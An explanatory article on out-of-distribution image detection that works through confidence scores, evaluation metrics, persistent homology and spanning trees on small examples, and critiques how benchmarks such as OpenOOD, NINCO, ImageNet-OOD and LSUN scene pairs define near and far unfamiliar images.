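# Topological and graph-based detection of out-of-distribution images

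## What is an out-of-distribution image, and what can graphs and topology measure about it?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns one of these classes to every image it receives, including pictures of things that are not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing such images, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier whose users upload selfies and a self-driving system that should hand control to the driver when it meets an object it has never seen.

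Most detectors use the classifier's confidence, or where an image lies relative to the training images in the network's internal representation. A smaller group builds a graph or measures a shape instead, often with tools from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect.

### A confident answer about an unknown object

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes and horses. A network trained on it has one output for each class. If it receives a picture of a bicycle, none of the classes is right, and the sensible response would be to give each a probability of about 10%. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured the probabilities that such a network gives its top class. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the average was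 94.9%, and the network misclassified 8.87% of the images. The average was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a related collection of photographs in a hundred other classes, and it was higher, at 82.5%, on smoothed random noise.

The cause lies partly in the last step of the network. Before that step the network has reduced the image to a vector of numbers, its features (512 of them in ResNet18, a common architecture). From the features it computes one class score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

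p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Only the differences between scores matter here, and the exponential magnifies them. If nine of ten classes have equal scores and the tenth leads by 3, the tenth has a probability of 69%. With a lead of 5, it has 94%. The probabilities always add up to 1 and there is no output for "none of these", so a modest lead for one wrong class looks like near certainty.

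Hein and colleagues also proved that the problem goes deeper than bad luck in training. Their theorem concerns networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing factor. Beyond some point the input stays in one region for good, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the factor, and the top probability tends to 1. (The theorem needs a mild condition, that no two classes have identical linear functions in that region.)

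Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover images. The experiments suggest that these bounds do little to prevent high confidence. The authors scaled up random noise until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images.

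### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the classifier's training images, while out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from a different one. This definition is broad, and the literature separates two kinds of difference between sources.

Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear, while covariate shift is a change in how the same classes look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that never learned that class, and covariate shift with a system that may perform worse at night even though it has learned every category in view. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also uses the night-time example and describes it as a shift in the features for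 contrast and brightness.

Yang and colleagues describe this using a joint distribution P(X, Y) of images X and labels Y. Covariate shift changes only P(X). Semantic shift changes P(Y) and therefore also P(X), since new classes bring new images. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses "semantic shift" to mean the appearance of new classes. However, Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term for a change in the relation between image and label, and they design their test for covariate shift only.

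The choice between semantic and covariate shift determines what counts as a detector's error. Flagging an ordinary truck photographed at night is a false alarm in a test of semantic shift but a correct detection in a test of covariate shift. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the focal point of OOD detection; researchers more often use covariate shift to check whether a classifier still gives correct answers. Many popular test pairs contain both shifts. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 may be tested on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Both the classes and the kind of picture are new, so a good result does not show which difference the detector responded to. Researchers also call OOD images near-OOD if they look much like the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not.

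### The simplest detector, and how to grade one

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the classifier's top probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as the detection score. The detector accepts an image if its MSP is above a threshold and flags it otherwise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says MSP is still not trivial to beat.

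Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that MSP can be useful even though it is often inflated, because a detector needs only an ordering. They found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. If familiar images tend to receive 98% and unfamiliar ones 91%, a threshold between them separates the two groups, even though neither number accurately measures confidence. Feature-space detectors, the main rivals of MSP, score an image by where its feature vector lies relative to those of training images, for example by its Mahalanobis distance from a class average or by the distance to its nearest neighbours.

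Any such score needs to be evaluated. For example, we can sort ten invented images, five ID and five OOD, from the most suspicious (lowest MSP) to the least.

| Rank | MSP | True kind | Share of images flagged so far that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | OOD | 1/1 |
| 2 | 0.55 | OOD | 2/2 |
| 3 | 0.62 | ID | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.71 | OOD | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | OOD | 4/5 |
| 6 | 0.88 | ID | 4/6 |
| 7 | 0.93 | ID | 4/7 |
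| 8 | 0.95 | OOD | 5/8 |
| 9 | 0.97 | ID | 5/9 |
| 10 | 0.99 | ID | 5/10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image. The five ID and five OOD images form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 score above all five OOD images, those at 0.93 and 0.88 above four each, and the one at 0.62 above two. That makes 20 of the 25 pairs correctly ranked, so the AUROC is 80%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing.

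FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so a lower value is better. With only five ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.62. The detector then also accepts three of the five OOD images (0.71, 0.80 and 0.95), which gives an FPR95 of 60%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is computed from the last column of the table. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Averaging the precision at the five rows where an OOD image appears gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.8 + 0.625) / 5, or 83.5%.

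If each ID image is replaced by ten copies, the test has 50 ID images and 5 OOD images with the same scores as before. AUROC stays at 80%, because 200 of 250 pairs are correct, and FPR95 stays at 60%. AUPR drops to 53%, even though the detector is the same, because there are ten times as many false alarms and no more correctly detected OOD images. The AUPR of a guessing detector also falls, from about 50% to about 9%, because it roughly equals the share of OOD images in the test. If ID images count as the class to find, the same 55 scores give an AUPR above 97%. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know the mix of images and which kind counted as positive.

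McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that make the difference explicit. Place the threshold at the score of each OOD image in turn, and call the share of ID images flagged at that threshold the false-alarm rate. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

AUPR = 1 − (share of ID images in the test) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of all images flagged)

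Only the second formula includes the mix of images. Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended AUPR as a companion measure because they considered AUROC not ideal when one kind of image is much rarer than the other. McDermott and colleagues reject the general form of that advice, which they found repeated across many fields. They argue that the real difference is that AUPR gives more weight to mistakes among the most suspicious images. In the ten-image example above, swapping the scores at ranks 3 and 4 corrects one mistake and raises AUPR from 83.5% to 88.5%. Swapping those at ranks 7 and 8 instead also corrects one mistake, but raises AUPR only to 85.3%. Either swap raises AUROC to 84%.

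AUROC is the safer number for comparing detectors across papers, because test sets differ in their mix of familiar and OOD images. But a detector with a good AUROC can still accept many OOD images. In the experiment by Hein and colleagues, MSP separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 85.6%, which counts as good on a scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel themselves call "debatable, imprecise". Yet a threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images also accepted 71.5% of the unfamiliar ones (the FPR95). *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports an easier case, in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on crops of TinyImageNet images. MSP reached an AUROC of 95.3% there, with an FPR95 of 34.7%.

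### Persistent homology on five points

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a weighted graph, each edge has a number that describes how its two nodes are related, such as a distance or a strength. Persistent homology is a method that records the scales at which connected pieces, loops and cavities appear and vanish in data. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (Mémoli and Singhal, 2019) sets out the theory for finite sets of points, but five points in a plane are enough to show how it works.

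Let four of the points be the corners of a rectangle, A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0), C = (3, 4) and D = (0, 4), and let the fifth be E = (3, 10), above the rectangle. We join every pair of points whose distance is at most some threshold, and increase the threshold from zero.

| Threshold | New edges | Separate pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 | none |
| 3 | A–B, C–D | 3 | none |
| 4 | A–D, B–C | 2 | one opens |
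| 5 | A–C, B–D | 2 | it closes |
| 6 | C–E | 1 | none |

At threshold 0, every point is a separate piece. When two pieces merge, one of them counts as having vanished at that threshold. Two pieces vanish at 3, one at 4 and one at 6, and the last never vanishes. A feature's lifetime is the threshold at which it vanishes minus the threshold at which it appears, so the finite lifetimes here are 3, 3, 4 and 6. The persistence diagram is the list of these pairs of thresholds, here (0, 3) twice, (0, 4), (0, 6) and (0, ∞). H0 denotes the part of the calculation that deals with connected pieces. Some authors use the radius of a growing ball around each point as the threshold instead of the distance between points, which halves all the numbers.

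Loops belong to H1. At threshold 4, the four sides of the rectangle close into a loop around an empty middle. The usual construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, fills in a triangle once all three of its corners are within the threshold of one another. At threshold 5, the length of the diagonals, triangles cover the rectangle and the loop vanishes, so its lifetime is 5 − 4 = 1. Hollow cavities belong to H2, and solid tetrahedra fill them in the same way.

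Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) note in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* that the full construction on n points can contain as many as 2ⁿ building blocks, counting points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. Because the computation grows so steeply, most applications to neural networks stop at H0 or H1 and work with samples of the data.

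### Lifetimes and spanning trees

Connected pieces can be found with much less computation by using a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all nodes of a graph without forming a loop, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm, a standard way to find it, goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps an edge only if it joins two pieces that were still separate. On the five points it keeps A–B, C–D, one of the two edges of length 4, and C–E, with lengths 3, 3, 4 and 6.

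These are the finite H0 lifetimes, which match the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree for any set of points. The growing threshold adds edges in the same order as Kruskal's algorithm, and one piece merges into another exactly when the algorithm keeps an edge, which happens n − 1 times for n points. The diagonals and the fourth side of the rectangle join points that are already connected, so they can affect loops but not H0.

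The average H0 lifetime is the average edge length of a minimum spanning tree, which is 4 in this example, and it doubles if all coordinates double. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) reasonably interprets a large total H0 lifetime as a sign of a fragmented cloud of points and a small one as a sign of a tight cluster. It also describes persistent homology as a purely topological measure that ignores exact distances, which is wrong for lifetimes because they are distances. A group of OOD images with long H0 lifetimes may have feature vectors in several separate clumps, or the vectors may just be more spread out.

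When edge weights express strength instead of distance, it makes sense to add the heaviest edges first. In a graph of a network's units, for instance, a heavy edge stands for a strong connection. Adding edges from heaviest to lightest, and again keeping only those that join separate pieces, produces the maximum spanning tree. Applied to the distances between the five points, this rule would keep A–E, B–E, D–E and C–E, with lengths of about 10.4, 10, 6.7 and 6. These edges form a star centred on E and share only C–E with the minimum tree.

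Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, use the heaviest-first order. All nodes are present from the start, at a weight of plus infinity, so every piece would have an infinite lifetime in the ordinary sense. They therefore drop the starting value and keep the weights at which pieces merge, which are the edge weights of the maximum spanning tree. Their graphs join each unit of one layer to the units of the next, and they choose to leave out loops. Yeh and Yang, who adopt the same construction, justify the omission by mistakenly stating that such two-layer graphs cannot contain a loop. Two units in one layer that both connect to the same two units in the next form a loop of four edges. The H0 calculation is still correct, but both methods discard the information in these loops.

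### What loops can add

The Mahalanobis distance relies on the mean and covariance of a cloud of points, which can be the same for clouds with different shapes. For example, points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have the same mean and covariance as points that evenly fill a disc of radius √2 (about 1.41). The circle has a large hole and the disc has none, so H1 separates them.

The fourth moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the centre, also differs between these two, so topology is not the only way to tell them apart. Kaleche (2026) constructed a harder pair in *How fine a change can moments see?*, a filled disc and a ring with the same mean, covariance and fourth moment. The ring's inner radius is about 0.295 of its outer radius, and its points thin out towards the edge. In samples of 1,200 points, the longest loop lifetime was 0.455 for the ring and 0.118 for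 the disc.

So persistent homology can distinguish some shapes that some simpler statistics cannot. This doesn't show that data from real networks contain such shapes, and Kaleche's own experiments are discouraging. On artificially altered streams of real embedding vectors, wherever persistent homology worked, a statistic based on the fourth moment worked at least as well. Persistent homology also took 116 times as much computation.

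### What the stability theorems guarantee

Papers in this field often appeal to stability theorems, which limit how much a persistence diagram can change when the data change a little. The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by matching the points of one with those of the other, with the option of matching a point to a lifetime of zero. Each matching has a largest shift in scale, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest such value over all matchings. *A statistical framework for analyzing shape in a time series* (2023) states a version for clouds of points, in which the bottleneck distance is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the clouds, and credits the original theorem to David Cohen-Steiner, Herbert Edelsbrunner and John Harer. In the five-point example, if no point moves by more than δ, no distance between two points changes by more than 2δ, and neither does any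 entry in the diagram. If E moves up by half a unit, its lifetime goes from 6 to 6.5 and the other three lifetimes stay the same.

Lacombe and colleagues give the corresponding result for graphs. If no edge weight changes by more than δ, no entry in the diagram moves by more than δ. They combine this with a bound on how strongly a network can magnify a change in its input, and conclude that two nearly identical images produce similar diagrams. The bound is a product of one factor per layer, so it can be very loose for a deep network.

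The guarantee covers small movements of all the points but offers little assurance when one new point is added far from the rest. Without E, the lifetimes would be 3, 3 and 4; adding this single outlier introduces the lifetime of 6. This sensitivity may be useful for a detector, but it means that "robust to noise" overstates the guarantee.

The other, more serious limit is that the theorems guarantee similar diagrams for similar data but not different diagrams for different data. If all five points move a hundred units to the right, the distances between them stay the same, so the persistence diagram is identical, although a detector that measured distance from the original position would detect the shift. Similarly, persistent homology applied only to a batch of OOD images would miss that their feature vectors lie far from the training data if they were spaced in the same way. Lacombe and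 colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own method, noting that a small bound is not crucial because they want observations to separate. Only experiments can show whether ID and OOD images do separate.

### Three things to turn into a graph or a shape

The methods in this field apply these tools to different objects. Lacombe and colleagues, and later Yeh and Yang, build an activation graph from the network's connections as it processes one image. Each unit is a node, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the sending unit's output multiplied by the connection's learned weight. The graph shows how strongly the image uses each connection. Edge weights differ from image to image on the same network, so a single image is enough to compute a score.

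Datta and colleagues treat each image's feature vector as a point, with 512 coordinates in their ResNet18 networks, and use persistent homology to describe how the points are spaced. A single point has no spacing to describe, so the method needs a group of images. They used groups of 25 to 150. A long average lifetime of the topological features indicates that a group is unusual but doesn't identify the image responsible.

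*Visual Concept Networks* (Ganguly, Gupta and Chaudhary, 2024) builds a concept graph from the objects in an image. An object detector finds the objects, each kind of object becomes a node, and edges join objects that appear together. A graph embedding converts the whole graph into a fixed-length vector, which an ordinary statistical classifier uses to judge whether the scene is familiar. The method does not use persistent homology. Its judgement depends on which objects the detector found and how they are arranged, so it can be no more reliable than the detector's list of objects.

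## What makes an unfamiliar image near or far, and how should a test be built?

Near-OOD images resemble the training classes and far-OOD images do not, but resemblance can mean several things. Two classes can be close in meaning, as buses and trucks are. Two classes with unrelated meanings can also look alike in pictures. And a classifier can confuse two classes that a person would not.

Researchers usually measure how close two categories are in meaning with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree from broad terms to narrow ones. Distance in the tree often doesn't match visual similarity. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of the Aqualung, a breathing apparatus that is far from "scuba diver" in the tree, even though nearly all the pictures labeled with either name show a diver wearing one.

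Classifiers can confuse objects that most people can tell apart. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best detector accepted 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and most people would struggle with these too. It also accepted 84% of pictures of donuts, which the network took for bagels, though most people would have no trouble telling the two apart.

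*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) describes a baseline network, trained on CIFAR-10, that rated some pictures of willow trees and forests as more typical of its training data than almost any real CIFAR-10 test image. The closest class was "frog". A second network was trained with an extra objective, which pulls altered copies of one image together in feature space and pushes different images apart. It rated one of the same willow trees as less typical than 75% of the ID images. Nearness in this sense therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on the image.

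Benchmarks also differ in how they define near and far. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used package of tests, calls an OOD set near if it differs from the ID set only by semantic shift, and far if it also has an obvious covariate shift. Ganguly and colleagues require OOD labels to be absent from the ID set, yet they give the change from SVHN (house numbers) to MNIST (handwritten digits) as an example of near-OOD. This is a mistake, because both collections show the digits 0 to 9. A good classifier of house numbers should read a handwritten 7 as a 7, but a detector may get a high score on this test for rejecting it.

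### Measuring nearness with confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues proposed a number for nearness, the confusion log probability (CLP). It measures how often classifiers mistake OOD images for ID classes even after training on both. The calculation starts by combining the labelled ID and OOD sets and training N classifiers to recognise all the classes of both; Winkens and colleagues used five ResNet-34 networks. For each held-out image x, the probabilities that the classifiers give to class k are averaged:

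c_k(x) = [p_1(k | x) + … + p_N(k | x)] / N

The second step adds up c_k(x) over the ID classes only, averages the sums over the OOD test images, and takes the logarithm:

CLP = log( average over OOD images x of [ sum over ID classes k of c_k(x) ] )

Suppose three OOD images receive total ID probabilities of 30%, 10% and 5%. The average is 15%, so the CLP is about −1.9. A CLP closer to zero means the OOD images are nearer to the ID set. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the CIFAR-100 class "leopard" has a CLP of −1.93 and "oak tree" has −5.34, which correspond to average probabilities of about 14.5% and 0.5%. This makes sense because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs but no trees.

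CIFAR-100 classes vary widely in their distance from CIFAR-10. Their CLP runs from −7.4 to −0.8, while that of the SVHN digits runs from −12.1 to −7.6. The farthest CIFAR-100 class is therefore barely nearer than the nearest digit, although most benchmarks label all of CIFAR-100 near-OOD. The measure is also asymmetric. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the ten CIFAR-10 classes all fall between −4.5 and −2.6, so Winkens and colleagues treat only that direction as a purely near test. MSP had its lowest AUROC there, 77.1%, against 86.4% in the other direction and 89.9% on SVHN.

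CLP has two weaknesses. It averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so three images with 44%, 0.5% and 0.5% have the same CLP as the three above, although only one of them is confusing. It also relies on classifiers trained on the OOD classes, unlike the network under test. A classifier trained on both trees and frogs can easily tell them apart, but a network trained on frogs but not trees may not be able to.

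### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardized the in-distribution (ID) datasets, the out-of-distribution datasets paired with each, and the images used for tuning. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a standard benchmark.

| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
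|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | held-out part of OpenImage-O |

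Textures contains close-ups of patterns, Places365 contains scenes, and the iNaturalist images show plants. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computation.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours. The protocol sets aside a small part of the ID test images (1,000 for CIFAR, 5,000 for ImageNet-1K) and combines them with the OOD tuning images. The setting with the best AUROC on this mixture is then used in the final test, which has different images. The reported near and far scores are averages over the sets in each group. For CIFAR, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlap with the ID classes.

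For CIFAR, test sets are classed as near or far by the content of their images. Zhang and colleagues found this too ambiguous for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so there they classed the sets that were hard for existing detectors as near. Near-OOD is therefore harder almost by definition on ImageNet, while on CIFAR this is an empirical finding.

The tuning images share no classes with the test images, but they come from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, which are also test sets. Tuning can therefore fit a detector to the look of a source on which it is later tested.

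A second version of the ImageNet tests, called full-spectrum, adds blurred, noisy, redrawn or newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ID images. The detector has to accept these and still flag new classes, so detecting covariate shift alone no longer improves its score.

### How large is the gap, and which tests are saturated?

On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50 network, MSP reached an AUROC of 76.0% on the near sets and 85.2% on the far sets in OpenOOD v1.5. ASH, which sets small feature values to zero before scoring, reached 78.2% and 95.7%, a gain of about two points on the near sets and more than ten on the far sets. Ganguly and colleagues justify their new benchmark partly by saying that results on OpenOOD are saturated at near-perfect levels. That is roughly true of some far sets but not of the near sets for ImageNet.

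Sets labeled far are not always easier to detect than sets labeled near. On CIFAR-100, MSP did slightly better on the near sets (80.3%) than on the far ones (77.8%).

*CADRef* (2025) gives separate scores for each OOD set. The table combines its results for 15 detectors on ResNet-50 with Bitterwolf and colleagues' count of supposedly OOD images that show a known class.

| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | MSP, AUROC | Best of 15 detectors, AUROC | Images with a known class |
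|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 88.4% | 97.9% | 2.5% |
| Textures | 80.5% | 97.9% | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 85.0% | 93.9% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 28.6% | 80.9% | 20.2% |

iNaturalist is close to saturated. Across the seven networks in *CADRef*, the best detector for each network scored between 94.0% and 97.9% on it. On Textures the range was 89.1% to 97.9%, so that set is saturated only for some networks. ImageNet-O remained hard for all seven, with best scores between 75.8% and 83.3%.

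MSP scored 28.6% on ImageNet-O with a ResNet-50, largely because of how the set was made. Its creators selected images on which that network was confident, and this confidence makes MSP fail. With the other six networks, MSP scored between 48.8% and 58.8%, or about chance.

Some small benchmarks are also unsolved. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2026), Regmi tested MSP on five far sets. MSP scored 91.1% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set but only 78.5% with CIFAR-100.

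### Scene pairs and WordNet groups

Ganguly and colleagues built their tests from LSUN, a collection of photographs in ten scene categories, each with 120,000 to 3 million images. Seven categories are indoor (bedroom, living room, dining room, kitchen, classroom, conference room and restaurant) and three are outdoor (bridge, tower and church). One category serves as ID and another as OOD.

The ten categories form 45 pairs, which are divided only by whether they mix indoor and outdoor scenes, although the stated criterion is semantic closeness. The 21 mixed pairs, such as church against dining room, are far. The other 24 are near, which puts bedroom against classroom in the same group as dining room against living room. A detector could do well on the far pairs by detecting sky. The experiments used one pair from each group. Scores were about 90% for church against dining room and mostly below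 60% for living room against dining room.

Their argument for scenes with several objects is good. CIFAR images mostly show a single object, whereas a camera in a car or a home captures many at once, and the combination of objects makes a room a kitchen. LSUN also has the advantage that both sides of each pair come from the same collection.

But scenes make it harder to say what is OOD. For an object classifier, Bitterwolf and colleagues can require that no known class appears anywhere in an OOD image. No such rule works for scenes, because chairs and tables appear in most indoor categories and one photograph may show a living room that is also a dining room. The scenes are also all ordinary, so the pairs do not test whether a detector notices familiar objects in a wrong combination.

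The test therefore depends heavily on the scene labels, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as machine-annotated. Machine labelling makes it practical to label millions of images, but errors in the labels lower the score that even a perfect detector can reach. If, for example, 10% of the images on each side really belonged to the other category, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 90%. Ganguly and colleagues do not report the actual error rate for their pairs. Mistakes are also more likely between similar rooms, so they would lower the near scores most and exaggerate the gap between near and far. A person could estimate the error rate by checking a few hundred images per category, which would take an afternoon or so.

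The second task is to assign ImageNet images to broad, top-level WordNet groups, with "entities" and "natural objects" as examples. These examples overlap, since a natural object is a kind of entity in WordNet. More importantly, the task has no unfamiliar group. The classifier trains on all the groups and then sorts new images among them, which is ordinary classification at a coarse level. An OOD test would have to leave a whole group out of training.

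Even then, the level of the tree would matter. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle". It may in effect have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case a cat is a familiar kind of thing with an unfamiliar look. How broadly one reads the classes determines whether the cat is a semantic or a covariate shift.

### OOD sets that contain known objects

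Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. Of the images whose status was clear, 59.5% in Places and 57.0% in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, showed a known class. Sometimes a whole category overlapped with a known class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the image happened to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

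These images count against good detectors. One picture of a flying fox had oranges in the background. A strong network recognised the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, which counted as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When the researchers removed such images from Species, the FPR95 of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

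Suppose a share e of the OOD set shows known classes, and an ideal detector scores those images like ID images. It ranks them as more OOD than ID images in only half of comparisons, so its AUROC is 1 − e/2. Bitterwolf and colleagues found a share of 41.6% in SSB-hard, which limits AUROC to about 79%. SSB-hard is half of OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet, so some of the gap between near and far scores may come from this contamination.

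For Textures, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 87%, but the best detector in *CADRef* scored 97.9%. Even if it separated all the clean images perfectly, it must have scored at least 92% on the images that show a known class. It was flagging pictures such as close-ups of zebra stripes, although "zebra" is an ImageNet class. It may be responding to a pattern that fills the frame. Such a high score is not evidence that it detects the absence of known objects.

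In response, Bitterwolf and colleagues built a clean set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and left out the ambiguous ones. To remind themselves what to look for, they displayed the five ImageNet classes that a vision transformer ranked most likely for each image. This is practical, but ImageNet objects outside those five classes may have been easier to overlook.

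They also recommend reporting each class separately, because an average can hide a complete failure on one class, like the one on fur seals. To test far-OOD detection, they provide 17 kinds of artificial images, such as plain black ones. A detector fails on a kind if it accepts more than 10% of those images. A Mahalanobis detector on one ConvNeXt network accepted every black image, while MSP on the same network rejected them all. Far-OOD images are therefore not always easy to detect, and a covered or broken camera produces such images in practice.

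### A new class or a new kind of picture?

A clean OOD set can still differ from the ID set in style, source or image quality. ImageNet-OOD is meant to remove those differences. It contains 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, which was produced by the same process as ImageNet-1K. It excludes every class above or below a known class in WordNet. It also excludes all living things, because WordNet handles them inconsistently and, for example, does not list "herbivore" above "cattle". The authors then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the known ones, and six more hours reviewing images.

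Averaged over 13 networks, newer detectors had almost no advantage over MSP on ImageNet-OOD. MSP scored 79.8% and a version of ASH 79.5%, and none of the eight newer detectors beat MSP by as much as one point. On OpenImage-O, which has a different source, MSP scored 84.6% and the same version of ASH 90.1%. In another test, sketches of known classes counted as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD. All nine detectors scored below 50%, which means that they tended to rate sketches of familiar objects as more likely to be OOD than photographs of unfamiliar ones. MSP scored highest, at 46.4%, and a nearest-neighbour detector lowest, at 26.3%.

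Another check used networks with random weights. These have learned nothing, so no image should be more familiar than another and every detector should score about 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs more often than chance and noisy ones less often. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors can pick up covariate shift even when the network has learned nothing about the classes. The check takes little compute and would be useful for any new benchmark.

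ImageNet-OOD leaves out living things and lookalikes, which removes many of the nearest cases, including the fur seals and spiders that NINCO keeps. Testing on both sets is better than testing on either alone.

Resolution is a cruder version of the same problem. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink most other photographs to match. Zhang and colleagues exclude Liang and colleagues' resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. *CADRef* still includes the resized LSUN set in its CIFAR tests, and matches the size of all OOD images to the ID set. Matching sizes does not solve the problem if the shrinking leaves artefacts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoid this problem because both come from the Tiny Images collection.

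### Tuning on the answers

Several early detectors, including that of Liang and colleagues, were tuned on the same OOD images they were then tested on. Their scores therefore describe performance when the user already knows what the unfamiliar images will look like. A milder leak can occur even in a careful benchmark. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes in the OOD images available for training also appeared in the test, which, as Zhang and colleagues admit, silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

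The main LSUN experiments by Ganguly and colleagues have a strong form of this problem. They fitted the final classifier on images of both churches and dining rooms, then tested it on other images from the same two categories. A high score shows that a classifier can learn to separate the two when given examples of each, but not that a system fitted only on churches would flag a dining room as unfamiliar. They also ran a version fitted only on ID images, which they call zero-shot, and this is the version to compare with other detectors.

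### Familiar backgrounds and close relatives

Regmi separates two difficult cases that a simple near/far split can fail to distinguish. He treats an image as a combination of features that define its class and features of its environment. In the Waterbirds collection, the classes are waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background.

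A *spurious* OOD image has a familiar environment but not a familiar class, like a stretch of water without a waterbird. A *fine-grained* OOD image has class features very similar to the known ones; Regmi gives a hen as an example for Waterbirds. A *conventional* OOD image differs in both class and environment. A spurious image would be far in meaning but near in background, so a test with only "near" and "far" groups could put it in either.

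MSP had an AUROC of 77.2% on the spurious images for Waterbirds and 82.5% on those for the CelebA face dataset. On fine-grained tests, it had 80.5% for aircraft and 87.1% for cars. Its FPR95 was between 56% and 64% in all four cases, so a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted more than half of the OOD images as in-distribution.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their features may have been trained on classes that are new to the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found no substantial extra benefit for classes that had also appeared in pretraining. This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out the effect for aircraft or cars.

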